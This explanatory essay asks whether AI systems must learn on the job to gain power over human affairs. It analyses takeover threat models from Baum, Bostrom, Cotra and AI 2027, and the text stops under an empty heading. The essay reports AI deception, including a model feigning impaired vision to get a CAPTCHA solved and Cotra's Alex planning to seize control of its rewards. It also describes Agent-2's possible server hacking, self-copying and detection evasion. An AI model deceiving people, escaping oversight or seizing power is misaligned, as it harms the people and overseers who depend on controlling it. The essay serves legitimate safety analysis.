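# Does an AI system need to learn on the job to gain real-world power?

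## Frozen models, learning in deployment, and the claim about power

A large language model is a neural network that produces text and computer code, and can operate other software once a developer connects it to the right tools. It acquires nearly all of its abilities before release. The company that builds it trains it, tests it and fixes its internal settings, and nothing a customer teaches it after release changes those settings. Experienced human employees, by contrast, learned much of what makes them valuable to an organisation after they started work there.

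Some prominent people in the field think this difference is a main obstacle to building an AI that could do most human jobs. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that August that the problem might be easier than it looks. The argument was about how general and useful AI could become, but it also applies to power. Running a business, winning a political fight or steering an institution takes knowledge that outsiders pick up mainly by dealing with the people involved. An AI system that cannot learn this way might never gain much control over human affairs, however able it is otherwise. Whether that follows depends on what counts as learning and what gaining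 control would take.

### From training to release

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network's outputs become useful. Whatever the model learned in training is stored in its weights.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed scenario of the next few years, describes how the network progresses. Early on, it has something like reflexes, and completes "Pleased to meet" with "you". After roughly an internet's worth of text, it holds vast amounts of knowledge and can imitate almost any author. Developers then train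 the model to follow instructions, often with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

A further stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose success a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Because this takes a great many attempts, it suits domains that a developer can simulate, reset, and have the model try thousands of times. One can call these domains rehearsable.

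Before release, the developer tests the model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that relying on these tests means assuming the system will not change afterwards. Most models are frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed after release, whatever they encounter in use. Praising a chatbot for a good answer, for example, does not change its weights. Transformer considers this a good thing given present techniques, because users could easily turn a model racist if it updated on everyone's feedback, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time. The company can still train a frozen model further and release a new version. If an AI system did that work instead of the engineers, it would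 produce a successor model, a possibility that complicates the debate.

A frozen model can still learn from its context window, which is the text it can use at one time, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results its tools return. If a user shows it how an office lays out three invoices, it will lay out the fourth the same way. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Context windows have since grown much longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. But the window empties when the session ends.

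The usual remedy is external memory, in which software saves notes or records outside the weights and puts them back into the context window in a later session. When Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember a returning user, it has drawn on a separate database of this kind. Transformer compares this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and can only check his notes, including clues tattooed on his body.

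### What counts as learning on the job

Leonard does get things done, though, and people disagree about whether his method counts as learning. Transformer uses the word only for changes to the weights, and concludes that a model with a database still cannot learn from its mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues say learning can also happen in the database, and even in the context window. Defining the term by results avoids this dispute, which is partly about a word. *Learning on the job* is lasting improvement at a role, gained from doing it, with few examples and sparse feedback, whether the improvement is stored in the weights or in a database.

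An imaginary case illustrates the definition. Marta becomes office manager of a university department, having never worked in a university. She can learn the procedures from the handbook, but not that the bursar rejects almost any purchase request that arrives after the fifteenth of the month, that one professor's "fine by me" means he will object in the meeting, or that the head of department decides nothing until her deputy has seen it. Nobody explains these things to Marta, but after six months she knows them. She now handles problems that would have defeated her in the first week, including some that nobody in the department has faced before.

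Her improvement is persistent, first of all. What she worked out in October still serves her in March, without anyone reminding her.

It is also sample-efficient, meaning that it produces a lot of skill from little experience. Marta has seen only one budget round. The bursar refused one of her requests without giving a reason, and she connected that with a colleague's remark in the corridor. A reinforcement-learning run on the same problem would need thousands of budget rounds, each with a clear score. The department holds one a year, and people can disagree about how well it went.

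Her new knowledge also hasn't displaced her old skills, so she can still do the bookkeeping she learned in her last job. Neural networks often fail at this. Training the weights on new material can abruptly erase earlier abilities, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting and have known about for more than 35 years.

All of this comes in degrees, and a system can have one part without the others. In-context learning is often impressively efficient, but it does not persist. Retraining the weights makes lasting changes, but it tends to need a lot of data and puts old skills at risk. Learning on the job is therefore distinct from *continual learning*, a looser term for any persistent updates to an AI system during deployment, in its weights, memory, instructions or tools, that leave its earlier abilities intact. A system that saves a note after every task is a continual learner,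 but it may still do Marta's job very badly.

### Four systems at the same desk

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify AI systems by where adaptation takes place. They start from a fully frozen system, which carries nothing over from one exchange to the next, and add three levels that can be combined: CL1, learning within a session; CL2, learning through an external store; and CL3, learning through changed parameters, chiefly weights. They use "frozen" for a system with no adaptation at all, but in the wider argument a frozen model is one with fixed weights, so CL1 and CL2 systems also count as frozen. The wider sense is the one that matters for the question of power, because almost nobody proposes to deploy a model without even a conversation history.

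If each kind of system did Marta's job for six months, the fully frozen one would handle every message as if it were the first. Its training covered how universities generally work and how people generally write budgets, so its advice on the first morning might well be better than Marta's, but it would still be giving the same advice on the last morning.

A CL1 system, such as an ordinary chatbot or an agent that works through a task step by step, gets better during a session. If someone gives it the handbook, last year's minutes and the bursar's emails, it may have spotted the pattern about the fifteenth by the afternoon. It starts the next session without what it learned, unless someone keeps the first session open or pastes the old record back in.

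Most of the practical effort has gone into CL2. Pacchiardi and colleagues include in this category memory that spans sessions, files of instructions for particular skills, agents that edit their own standing instructions, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. A CL2 system in the office can use whatever was saved, provided it retrieves the right note when needed.

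Deciding what to put in the store is hard. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) includes the instructions that one such system gives to a model after a successful task. The model must first work out why the attempt succeeded, then write at most three memory items, each with a title, a description of when to use it, and one to three sentences of advice. It should prefer concrete procedures to abstract principles, and it may not include names, identifiers or literal values from the task. That last rule makes sense if the aim is to do well on many similar tasks, since a lesson tied to one case will not transfer. In Marta's department, it would remove the most useful information. "The bursar refuses requests after the fifteenth" would become something like "submit requests early", which the model already knew. A prompt for an office should keep the names, but then the store fills up with particulars,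 and it becomes hard to find the one that bears on today's email. Marta also knows things she could not write down if asked, such as how she can tell when the professor says "fine" but doesn't mean it.

A CL3 system might retain that too. Its parameters change in response to what happens in the office, so the lesson need not be written down anywhere and could show up as slightly different judgement in every email the system drafts. This is the closest of the four to what happened to Marta. But one unexplained refusal may not be enough to teach the system the right thing, even if it changes the weights, and the risk of forgetting is greatest with this kind of system. The department would also find it harder to tell what the system had learned, because there would be no notes to read.

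### Learning in accounts of takeover

This matters for power only if gaining power requires knowledge like Marta's. A *takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over outcomes and humans can no longer reverse it. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) distinguishes two broad routes. One system may rapidly acquire enormous capabilities and overpower everyone else. Or people may profit from handing more and more of the economy and its infrastructure to many connected systems, until they can no longer take it back.

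The standard list of abilities an AI system would need to gain power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists his six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (improving one's own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Learning from experience is not on the list. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

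One could defend Bostrom's omission of field learning, because his list covers what a system can do, which is a separate question from how it gained those abilities. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, that writers on AI confuse learning with competence because the two occur together in humans. People learn by acting, but in standard reinforcement learning the training algorithm performs no actions, and "a trained agent learns nothing by acting". Humans also gain skills from individual experience and pass them on by teaching, whereas AI developers train systems on pooled data and pass skills on by copying files. On this view, an AI system could be a superb strategist without having learned anything in the field, so a list of superpowers would be right to leave field learning out.

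But the list may include learning under other names. In the reading group's summary of Bostrom's takeover story, an AI that is good at improving itself develops whichever superpowers it still lacks. For example, it might use its skill at AI research to build its own social skills. This is a kind of learning, though not Marta's kind. Strategizing involves more learning. Baum's description of it includes an awareness of the strategic environment and of what other actors can do. Someone has to find these things out, and for a particular ministry or boardroom they may not be in any training data. A commenter under *Superintelligence 8* made nearly the same point in 2014, arguing that intelligence alone would not bring extreme power, but that the knowledge and skills an intelligent system acquired might. The summary also reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain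 in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

Baum took Bostrom's six capabilities, added a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, and compared the set with the language models of the day. He put the risk in a deliberately simple formula:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that AI systems could take over, which depends on the six capabilities C1 to C6. P_K is the probability of catastrophe if they could, which depends on their goals, C7. Baum did not claim that these characteristics were strictly necessary or sufficient. His findings on the six capabilities date from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model.

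| Capability | What Baum found in the models of the time |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Models could improve by training on problems they had generated, a million coding problems in one experiment, but only in narrow fields; industrial research drove progress at the frontier |
| Strategizing | GPT-4 struggled to write sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, one of several failures at planning |
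| Social manipulation | Substantial promise: a model reportedly claimed to have impaired vision so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it |
| Hacking | Useful tools for human operators, short of conducting operations autonomously |
| Technology research | Aids to human scientists, with a habit of inventing facts; Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days |
| Economic productivity | Real gains, especially for less skilled workers, but loss-making business models and too little planning ability to run an economy |

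Baum concluded that these models had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being capable of takeover, and that strategizing was the most prominent gap. That assessment is out of date for current systems, but the comparison is still instructive because its table has no row for learning from experience. A model could have closed every gap in the table and still started each morning in Marta's office knowing nothing about the bursar. The table doesn't show whether that would have held the model back.

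Takeover scenarios have to be more specific than lists, because a story must explain where the system's skills come from. Two of the most influential are fairly explicit that their systems keep learning, although such stories are often said to assume this without saying so. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, and then deploys many copies to automate research. She states that training continues after deployment. Magma keeps training Alex on the copies' performance, and copies specialise in particular fields through a mixture of in-context learning and further training. Cotra considered a different future more likely than this simplified story. In that future, there is no real line between deploying one model and training the next, and the most advanced systems do most of their further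 training by "learning from doing".

Cotra does not argue that the takeover depends on continued training. When Alex leaves the lab, it already understands the world broadly, plans creatively and knows how its own training works. Continued training keeps providing rewards, which gives Alex one possible motive to seize control of them. It also lets Magma punish a failed attempt with a large negative reward, which Cotra expects would likely make Alex more patient and calculating. Neither would happen in the same way if Alex's weights were frozen. But she adds that seizing power looks like Alex's best strategy whether it wants reward or something else, so much of the story would still hold with frozen weights.

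*AI 2027* puts the assumption in a chapter title, "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". In January 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its model Agent-2 almost continuously, replacing the weights every day with a version trained on data that the previous day's version generated. This would be CL3 on Pacchiardi and colleagues' scale. But it is not much like Marta's six months, because most of Agent-2's training is practice rather than work on the job. It learns from video games, coding challenges, research tasks, synthetic data, and recordings of people solving long problems, for which OpenBrain pays billions of dollars.

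Kokotajlo and colleagues have their models progress more slowly at skills that are hard to rehearse. Agent-2 nearly matches the best humans at designing and running experiments, but in "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running, it is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Its successor, Agent-3, still lags in taste because feedback takes longer to arrive and data are scarcer. OpenBrain responds by making taste rehearsable too, with research challenges that a thousand copies tackle together for a score. The company's safety team also finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but how well it would fare over the following weeks is "unknown and in doubt". A copy on hacked servers would no longer receive daily updates, so it would be a frozen model unless it could arrange its own training.

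### Three versions of the claim

The claim that AI needs to learn on the job to gain power predates the recent debate, but these works mostly don't examine it. It combines several claims that need different evidence, and later sections test each one.

The strongest version of the claim is that no system could take over without learning on the job, whatever else it could do. Without such learning, P_T in Baum's formula would be zero. One credible way to take over without it would refute the claim. A system might be so good at hacking or technology research that it had little need to understand any institution from the inside. It might keep notes good enough to replace experience, or train a successor that already had the missing skills. Drexler's distinction also casts doubt on the claim, since pooled training data can supply competence that no single copy gained through its own experience.

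A more modest version of the claim is that a frozen system could gain power, but would need more copies, more human help, more failed attempts or a wait for the next round of training. Baum's formula leaves out time, so it cannot express this, but time may matter a great deal. As a system gathers influence, people investigate, repair security holes, change passwords, pass laws and switch things off. If a frozen system needed ten years for what a learning one could do in one, its opponents would have nine more years to notice. This handicap would work as a safeguard while it lasted, but better models might shrink it without any breakthrough in learning.

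Another claim is that learning on the job turns a useful system into a dangerous one. On this view, a frozen model may be worth a great deal of money, but it stays close to what its testers examined and gains no standing of its own where it works. A system that learned from its work would acquire the kind of knowledge that gives an insider leverage, as Marta does when she learns over six months whose signature nobody checks. Its conduct could also change. Pacchiardi and colleagues include among the possible failures of continual learning the gradual erosion of a system's safety properties through its experience in deployment. Learning would then raise both terms of Baum's formula, capability and goals. The claim could be true even if learning on the job is not necessary for takeover, because learning could still make takeover much more likely. Cotra's Alex is a difficult case for the claim,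 because it can already plan and is already inclined to deceive when it leaves the lab.

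## The case that gaining power requires learning on the job

Cotra's Alex can plan a takeover by the time it leaves the lab. Anyone who thinks that no system could gain power without learning on the job has to deny that a lab could build Alex, at least with the training methods companies now use. The reasons for denying it come from several writers, most of whom were discussing jobs rather than power. Put together in its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

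1. To take lasting control, AI systems would have to win contests among people and institutions, in business, politics, law or administration.
2. Winning these contests takes knowledge of particular people and circumstances. Most of it is unwritten and keeps changing, so training before release cannot supply it.
3. No developer can simulate the contests well enough for a model to rehearse them thousands of times.
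4. Skill at rehearsable tasks does not carry over far enough to make up for this.
5. Notes and long inputs do not preserve enough of what a system picks up in one session for it to keep improving over months.

The first four claims, if true, imply that a system would have to learn on the job to take control, but not where it would have to store what it learned. Only the fifth implies that a frozen model with a good set of notes could not take control.

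### Notes in place of practice

Dwarkesh Patel came to the fifth premise after spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to save himself work on his podcast (Patel, 2025, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*). He wanted models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him one passage at a time. These tasks were short and self-contained, and both the input and the output were text, so they should have suited a language model as well as any office work could.

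Patel rated the models five out of ten. He was impressed by that, and thought a model might well start out better than an average person at many tasks. But he complained that they stayed at five. Rewriting the prompt produced nothing like the improvement he saw in his human editors, who had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

The models did improve within a session. When Patel drafted an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. He wrote his own version, bluntly told the model that its suggestions were bad, and then got good ones for the next paragraph. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had picked up about his style. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code condenses long sessions into a summary to prevent such losses. Patel found that Claude Code still often undid improvements he and the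 model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

He compared this to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by playing, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. AI researchers met a version of this problem in the 1970s. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, they asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The resulting program lacked any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words.

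The saxophone comparison somewhat understates a language model's starting skill. Patel's students cannot play at all, whereas a model starts each session with a great deal of relevant skill. It is more like a professional saxophonist who joins a new band and could do quite well with a page of notes about how the band likes its endings. How much notes help depends on how much of the job can be put into words, and Patel limited his claim in this way. He expected summaries to be unreliable mainly outside software engineering, since most of what matters in software engineering is already text.

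Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in reply to the essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that companies just hadn't turned this into an easy feature. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this counts against Patel's pessimism more than against the premise about notes. Greenblatt's more damaging objection was that something else held the models back in most useful work. In software engineering, for instance, he thought they were typically bad at acting independently or simply got confused. If he was right, their failure to learn would become the main obstacle only after they had overcome the others.

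Patel's trial was also one person's experience with the models of early 2025, but much better models have not changed his mind on this point. In November 2026, he wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) found a gap in the same place through a more systematic assessment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of an educated adult's mental abilities. The paper divided human cognitive ability into ten areas worth 10 per cent each. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored a little under 60 per cent overall and zero for long-term memory storage. But the equal weights are a choice, and a system that stored no long-term memories could still score 90 per cent. That score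 would not show whether the system was nearly as useful as a person or hardly useful at all.

Patel thinks it would be much less useful. In his 2025 essay he estimated that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that workers do a hundred things a day that take judgement and context, and that these differ from person to person and day to day, so a company couldn't automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

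Others expected this sooner. A co-author of *AI 2027*, also replying to the essay, gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028, because AI systems that could program better than any human would speed up the research. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, Transformer reported. They disagreed with Patel about how long the problem would last, which matters a great deal if the problem is to serve as a safeguard, but their forecasts are consistent with his account of the problem itself.

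### Contests that happen only once

The trouble with the podcast tools began after release, but that doesn't explain why a company couldn't train the missing skills in beforehand. Patel addressed this question in June 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He started with a puzzle about computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and applications on someone's behalf. Success is easy to check, for example by seeing whether a parcel was ordered, yet models had improved at computer use much more slowly than at mathematics and coding, which are also easy to check.

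Patel mentioned several possible reasons, including a shortage of training data that combines text with images. He thought people underrated the need for a domain to be rehearsable as well as verifiable. To train a model to code, a company can set a thousand agents to work on identical copies of a piece of software with a missing feature. It cannot send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had named much the same conditions the previous November, in a post that Willison (2025) quoted.

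Companies can get round the Amazon problem by building imitation websites. This takes a lot of labour, but Patel expected AI programmers to take over the work and computer use to improve quickly once they did. He saw no similar way for an AI to practise building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably or helping a candidate win an election. An AI has to attempt these in the real world, the results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to see what difference it made.

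The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why this matters. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give the general problem as finding a policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ], summed from t = 0 to T

A policy is a rule for choosing an action a_t in a situation s_t at time t. Each step brings a reward r, and γ, a number at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. For a coding task, a developer can estimate that average by letting the model try repeatedly. In an election, if only winning counts, r is zero until the votes are counted. The candidate then gets a single value for the discounted sum of rewards, after thousands of actions, with no indication of which speeches or phone calls contributed to it. By the next election the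 voters and opponents have changed, so even a correct lesson may no longer apply. Patel acknowledged that researchers already treat learning in such settings as an open problem.

His examples were Lyndon Johnson and Elon Musk. If RL on rehearsable tasks produces general ability, he wrote, then an AI placed in Texas in 1948 should give better advice on winning Johnson's Senate seat than Johnson himself could, and an AI given $100 million in 2002 should be able to build SpaceX. Johnson's case shows how specific the necessary knowledge can be. He won the Democratic runoff by 87 votes out of almost a million, after late returns from South Texas, where a local political boss supported him. An adviser would have had to know about that boss and what he was prepared to do. With such a small margin, almost anything Johnson did that summer could have decided the result, so even he could have drawn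 the wrong lessons from winning.

These are very demanding tests. Many people win elections without Johnson's gifts, and an AI could gain a lot of influence while falling well short of him. Patel himself called it an open empirical question whether current training would generalise that far. Some parts of a campaign may be easier to simulate than others, so the claim that elections cannot be rehearsed needs checking against each part.

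Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more general reason to distrust simulators. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Anything an agent has learned is therefore an approximation that it must keep updating. They consider synthetic data, which AI systems or other programs generate for training, "a big mistake". On this view, the imitation websites that Patel expects to work would also leave something out.

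Dupoux and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a familiar engineering problem, the mismatch between a system's training data and the situations it meets later. They argue that a bigger training set does not solve this, because real life always contains cases that the training set lacked, and keeps changing.

Sutton's hypothesis may well be true, but it leaves open how good an approximation has to be. Pilots learn a great deal in simulators that differ from real aircraft in many ways. The hypothesis supports the case about power only if, in politics or business, the details a simulator leaves out often decide the outcome. The story of the South Texas boss suggests that they sometimes do.

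### Whether rehearsed skills carry over

AI companies' answer, as Patel described it, is a bet that a model that has practised millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments will learn the more general skill of making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. It would then not need an election simulator, just as Johnson didn't need one. It could arrive in Texas, read everything available, and learn the rest within the session.

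Ilya Sutskever has doubts about this step. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first student, but more extreme. He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, apologises, and then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He suspected that companies design training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models' benchmark scores are so much more impressive than their economic effects.

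Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation and said he wasn't sure. The first student has since turned out to be capable of remarkable things, which makes it harder to treat the students as a prediction. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points to the hundreds of important mathematical results that AI systems have produced. But mathematics is highly rehearsable, so these results show how far practice can take a system in a field that suits it, and are much weaker evidence about Texas.

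Sutskever also suggested that models lack something people have, a sense of how well a task is going before it ends. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone scores its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong. Researchers call this kind of early estimate a value function. Sutskever suspected that emotions partly play this role in humans, and recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

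A value function, which gives a sense of how things are going before the final result, is especially useful in politics and office life, where that result comes late. Marta can tell that a meeting is going badly long before the bursar refuses her request, and she can start learning from it that afternoon. Sutskever also said that anything one can do with a value function one can do without it, only more slowly. But when a candidate gets only one election every few years, learning without one could take decades.

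Greenblatt thought models and people differed only in degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much like a step of reinforcement learning. Models judge their own results less reliably and learn less from each one, but both weaknesses were already shrinking when he wrote.

AI models train on far more data than people learn from. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even ten trillion would be 50,000 times as much. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in training may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times, and for each skill the company needs hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes.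 The token comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it leaves out everything people take in besides words and what evolution had already built into their brains.

It also measures learning in training, while the companies' bet depends on learning within a session. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so a wasteful training process could still produce an efficient learner. Patel granted this and agreed that models had been getting better within a session. His evidence that they would fail over longer periods was thin. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told him that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel took this as a hint that skill at short tasks might not carry over to long ones, but admitted that he might be reading too much into it. He probably was, since Amodei meant the length of the input, and a company can train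 on longer inputs.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gives a more principled reason to expect a limit. He argues that nobody can make a continual learner by training a model to imitate one. Suppose a developer recorded everything Marta saw and did for six months and trained a model to predict her next action. The model might become good at acting like Marta as she was in month six. But her experiences changed her brain along the way, and the record shows only the results of those changes. To imitate her in a new job, with new people, the frozen model would have to work out how another six months of learning would change her without doing that learning itself, which in effect means running one learning algorithm inside another.

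Over short periods this seems possible, because in-context learning does something similar and emerged from training on prediction. So the argument gives a reason to expect that imitation will stop working somewhere between an afternoon and six months, but it doesn't establish when. It also covers only part of current training, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, whether or not any human has ever used the same method.

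Dupoux and colleagues suggest the cause is that engineers currently direct the system's learning by choosing the data, designing the rewards and deciding when to retrain. They propose having the system make these decisions itself. In their design, one component, System A, would learn from observation, as infants come to specialise in the sounds of their own language. Another, System B, would learn from action, as toddlers learn to walk. A controller, System M, would decide when to rely on each.

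Learning by observation and learning by action make up for each other's weaknesses. Observation works with huge amounts of data, but it is a poor way to tell causes from correlations and gives a system no way to decide what to find out next. Action reveals what causes what, but usually only after many attempts and with a clearly defined reward. A system that had already learned a compact model of its surroundings by observation would need fewer attempts, much as a sensible new employee watches for a few weeks and then tries something small. Notes alone would not provide this ability, because a system could have a perfect record of the past and still be bad at choosing what to try. But the proposal is a roadmap for an ability that current models may lack, and it can't show that combining the two kinds of learning is the only way to get it.

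### From usefulness to power

In Sutskever's idea of superintelligence, a system becomes powerful by learning on the job. His company, Safe Superintelligence, expects its system to learn from deployment. He has compared such a system to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little at first and goes out to learn a profession. Patel added that many copies could combine what they learned in different jobs.

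But these writers were mostly explaining why AI does not yet do people's jobs, or how to build AI that could. Patel was thinking about employees, and Sutskever about the gap between AI's test scores and its economic results. Dupoux and colleagues wanted systems that work reliably outside the lab. Their arguments support a conclusion about takeover only when combined with the first premise, that lasting control depends on winning the same kind of contest.

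The claim that gaining power requires learning on the job is quite plausible for the slower of Baum's two routes, in which people hand over more and more of the economy because doing so is profitable. On this route, a system would have to become useful before it became powerful, so anything that limited its usefulness would also limit its power. For example, people are unlikely to hand a department's budget to a system that still misunderstands the bursar.

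Gaining power depends much less on learning on the job if a system takes power quickly and against people's wishes. An employer wants the whole job done, including the parts the system is bad at, but a system trying to gain power can choose where to compete. If it is excellent at hacking and very bad at office politics, it can rely on hacking. It may also succeed despite a failure rate that no employer would accept, provided its failures go unnoticed, because one good intrusion could be enough.

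On the other hand, an AI system seeking power may face opponents who adapt to it, which most jobs don't involve. Patel's audience, for example, doesn't try to stop his video editor from understanding it. People who discover that an AI system is trying to take control will change their behaviour in response, and what the system learned about them in training will then be out of date. A system could therefore need to learn on the job more urgently in a struggle for power than in ordinary employment, especially if the struggle lasted long enough for the other side to adapt.

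The extra premise supports the conclusion that learning on the job is necessary only if it rules out every set of skills that a developer could train in advance and that would be enough to gain lasting control without further learning. Elections, court cases and markets are good examples of contests that are hard to rehearse, but these examples don't rule out an easier route to power.

Patel himself now considers an AI takeover "very plausible", as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in an October 2026 interview quoted in HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). He expected AI systems to exceed humanity in numbers, intelligence and speed within years, and worried that they would still be willing to falsify evidence and attack institutions, as some already had. He did not give learning on the job as a reason, but he was imagining systems that match humans in every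 cognitive domain, which could presumably learn as humans do.

A month later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he explained how they might get there. He predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, because AI systems would take over AI research. He still believes that today's models learn badly and that this limits their productivity. But he now treats learning as something that AI researchers, human or artificial, can measure and improve. One measure he suggests is how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. In 2025, Greenblatt had similarly guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning efficiently on the job.

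In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports an even shorter forecast from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. For that to happen, AI systems would have to acquire human-like learning very soon or take over without it.

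## The case that frozen models with long contexts and memory are enough

On the Big Technology Podcast, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz read Patel's complaint about the "huge huge problem" to Dario Amodei and asked for a response. Amodei said language models could affect the whole economy "even if we never solved continual learning". Amodei, who used to work in biology, imagined a Nobel-winning biologist who could not read new textbooks or absorb any new information. He said this would be a real handicap, but ten million such people would still make a lot of breakthroughs. The Singju Post (2025), which published a transcript, gives the episode's release date as 30 July, while Transformer dates the answer to August 2025.

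The comparison is too harsh on frozen models, since a real model can absorb new information throughout a session. It also ignores that ten million biologists who could not learn anything new could not use each other's papers, so someone else would have to apply each result to the next experiment. Large numbers help most when a problem splits into many separate pieces, as much of biology does. Dealing with the one bursar at Marta's university does not split up this way, and ten million copies of a system that could not learn his deadline would all miss it.

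### Training once, learning quickly

Amodei gave a fuller version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel raised a version of Rich Sutton's objection, that a system that could properly learn would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel. Amodei agreed that this was a real puzzle but guessed that it didn't matter.

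His reason was that training a model is only partly like educating a person. A human brain starts with structure that evolution gave it, whereas a model starts as random numbers, so training has to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in school. He placed in-context learning between what a person picks up on the spot and what they learn over years. If he is right, Patel's estimate that models need at least 50,000 times as much text as a child compares one person's upbringing with something closer to the history of the species. For a job, what matters is how quickly the model picks things up once it has been trained.

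Patel asked why, in that case, companies were still building environments to teach models particular programs such as Slack. Amodei answered that the aim was to give models practice on a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other writing, whereas GPT-2, which trained on a wide sample of the web, did. Amodei remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact task. He expected practice on many kinds of task to help models generalise in the same way.

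The comparison with evolution explains how a wasteful training process could produce a quick learner, but it can't show that AI training has done so. Even humans, the product of evolution, need months to learn a job. Amodei compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but said it was a little weaker and more short-term. He thought that this, together with what models learn in training, might be enough for his "country of geniuses in a data center", but said he didn't know for sure.

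### Arriving with the knowledge

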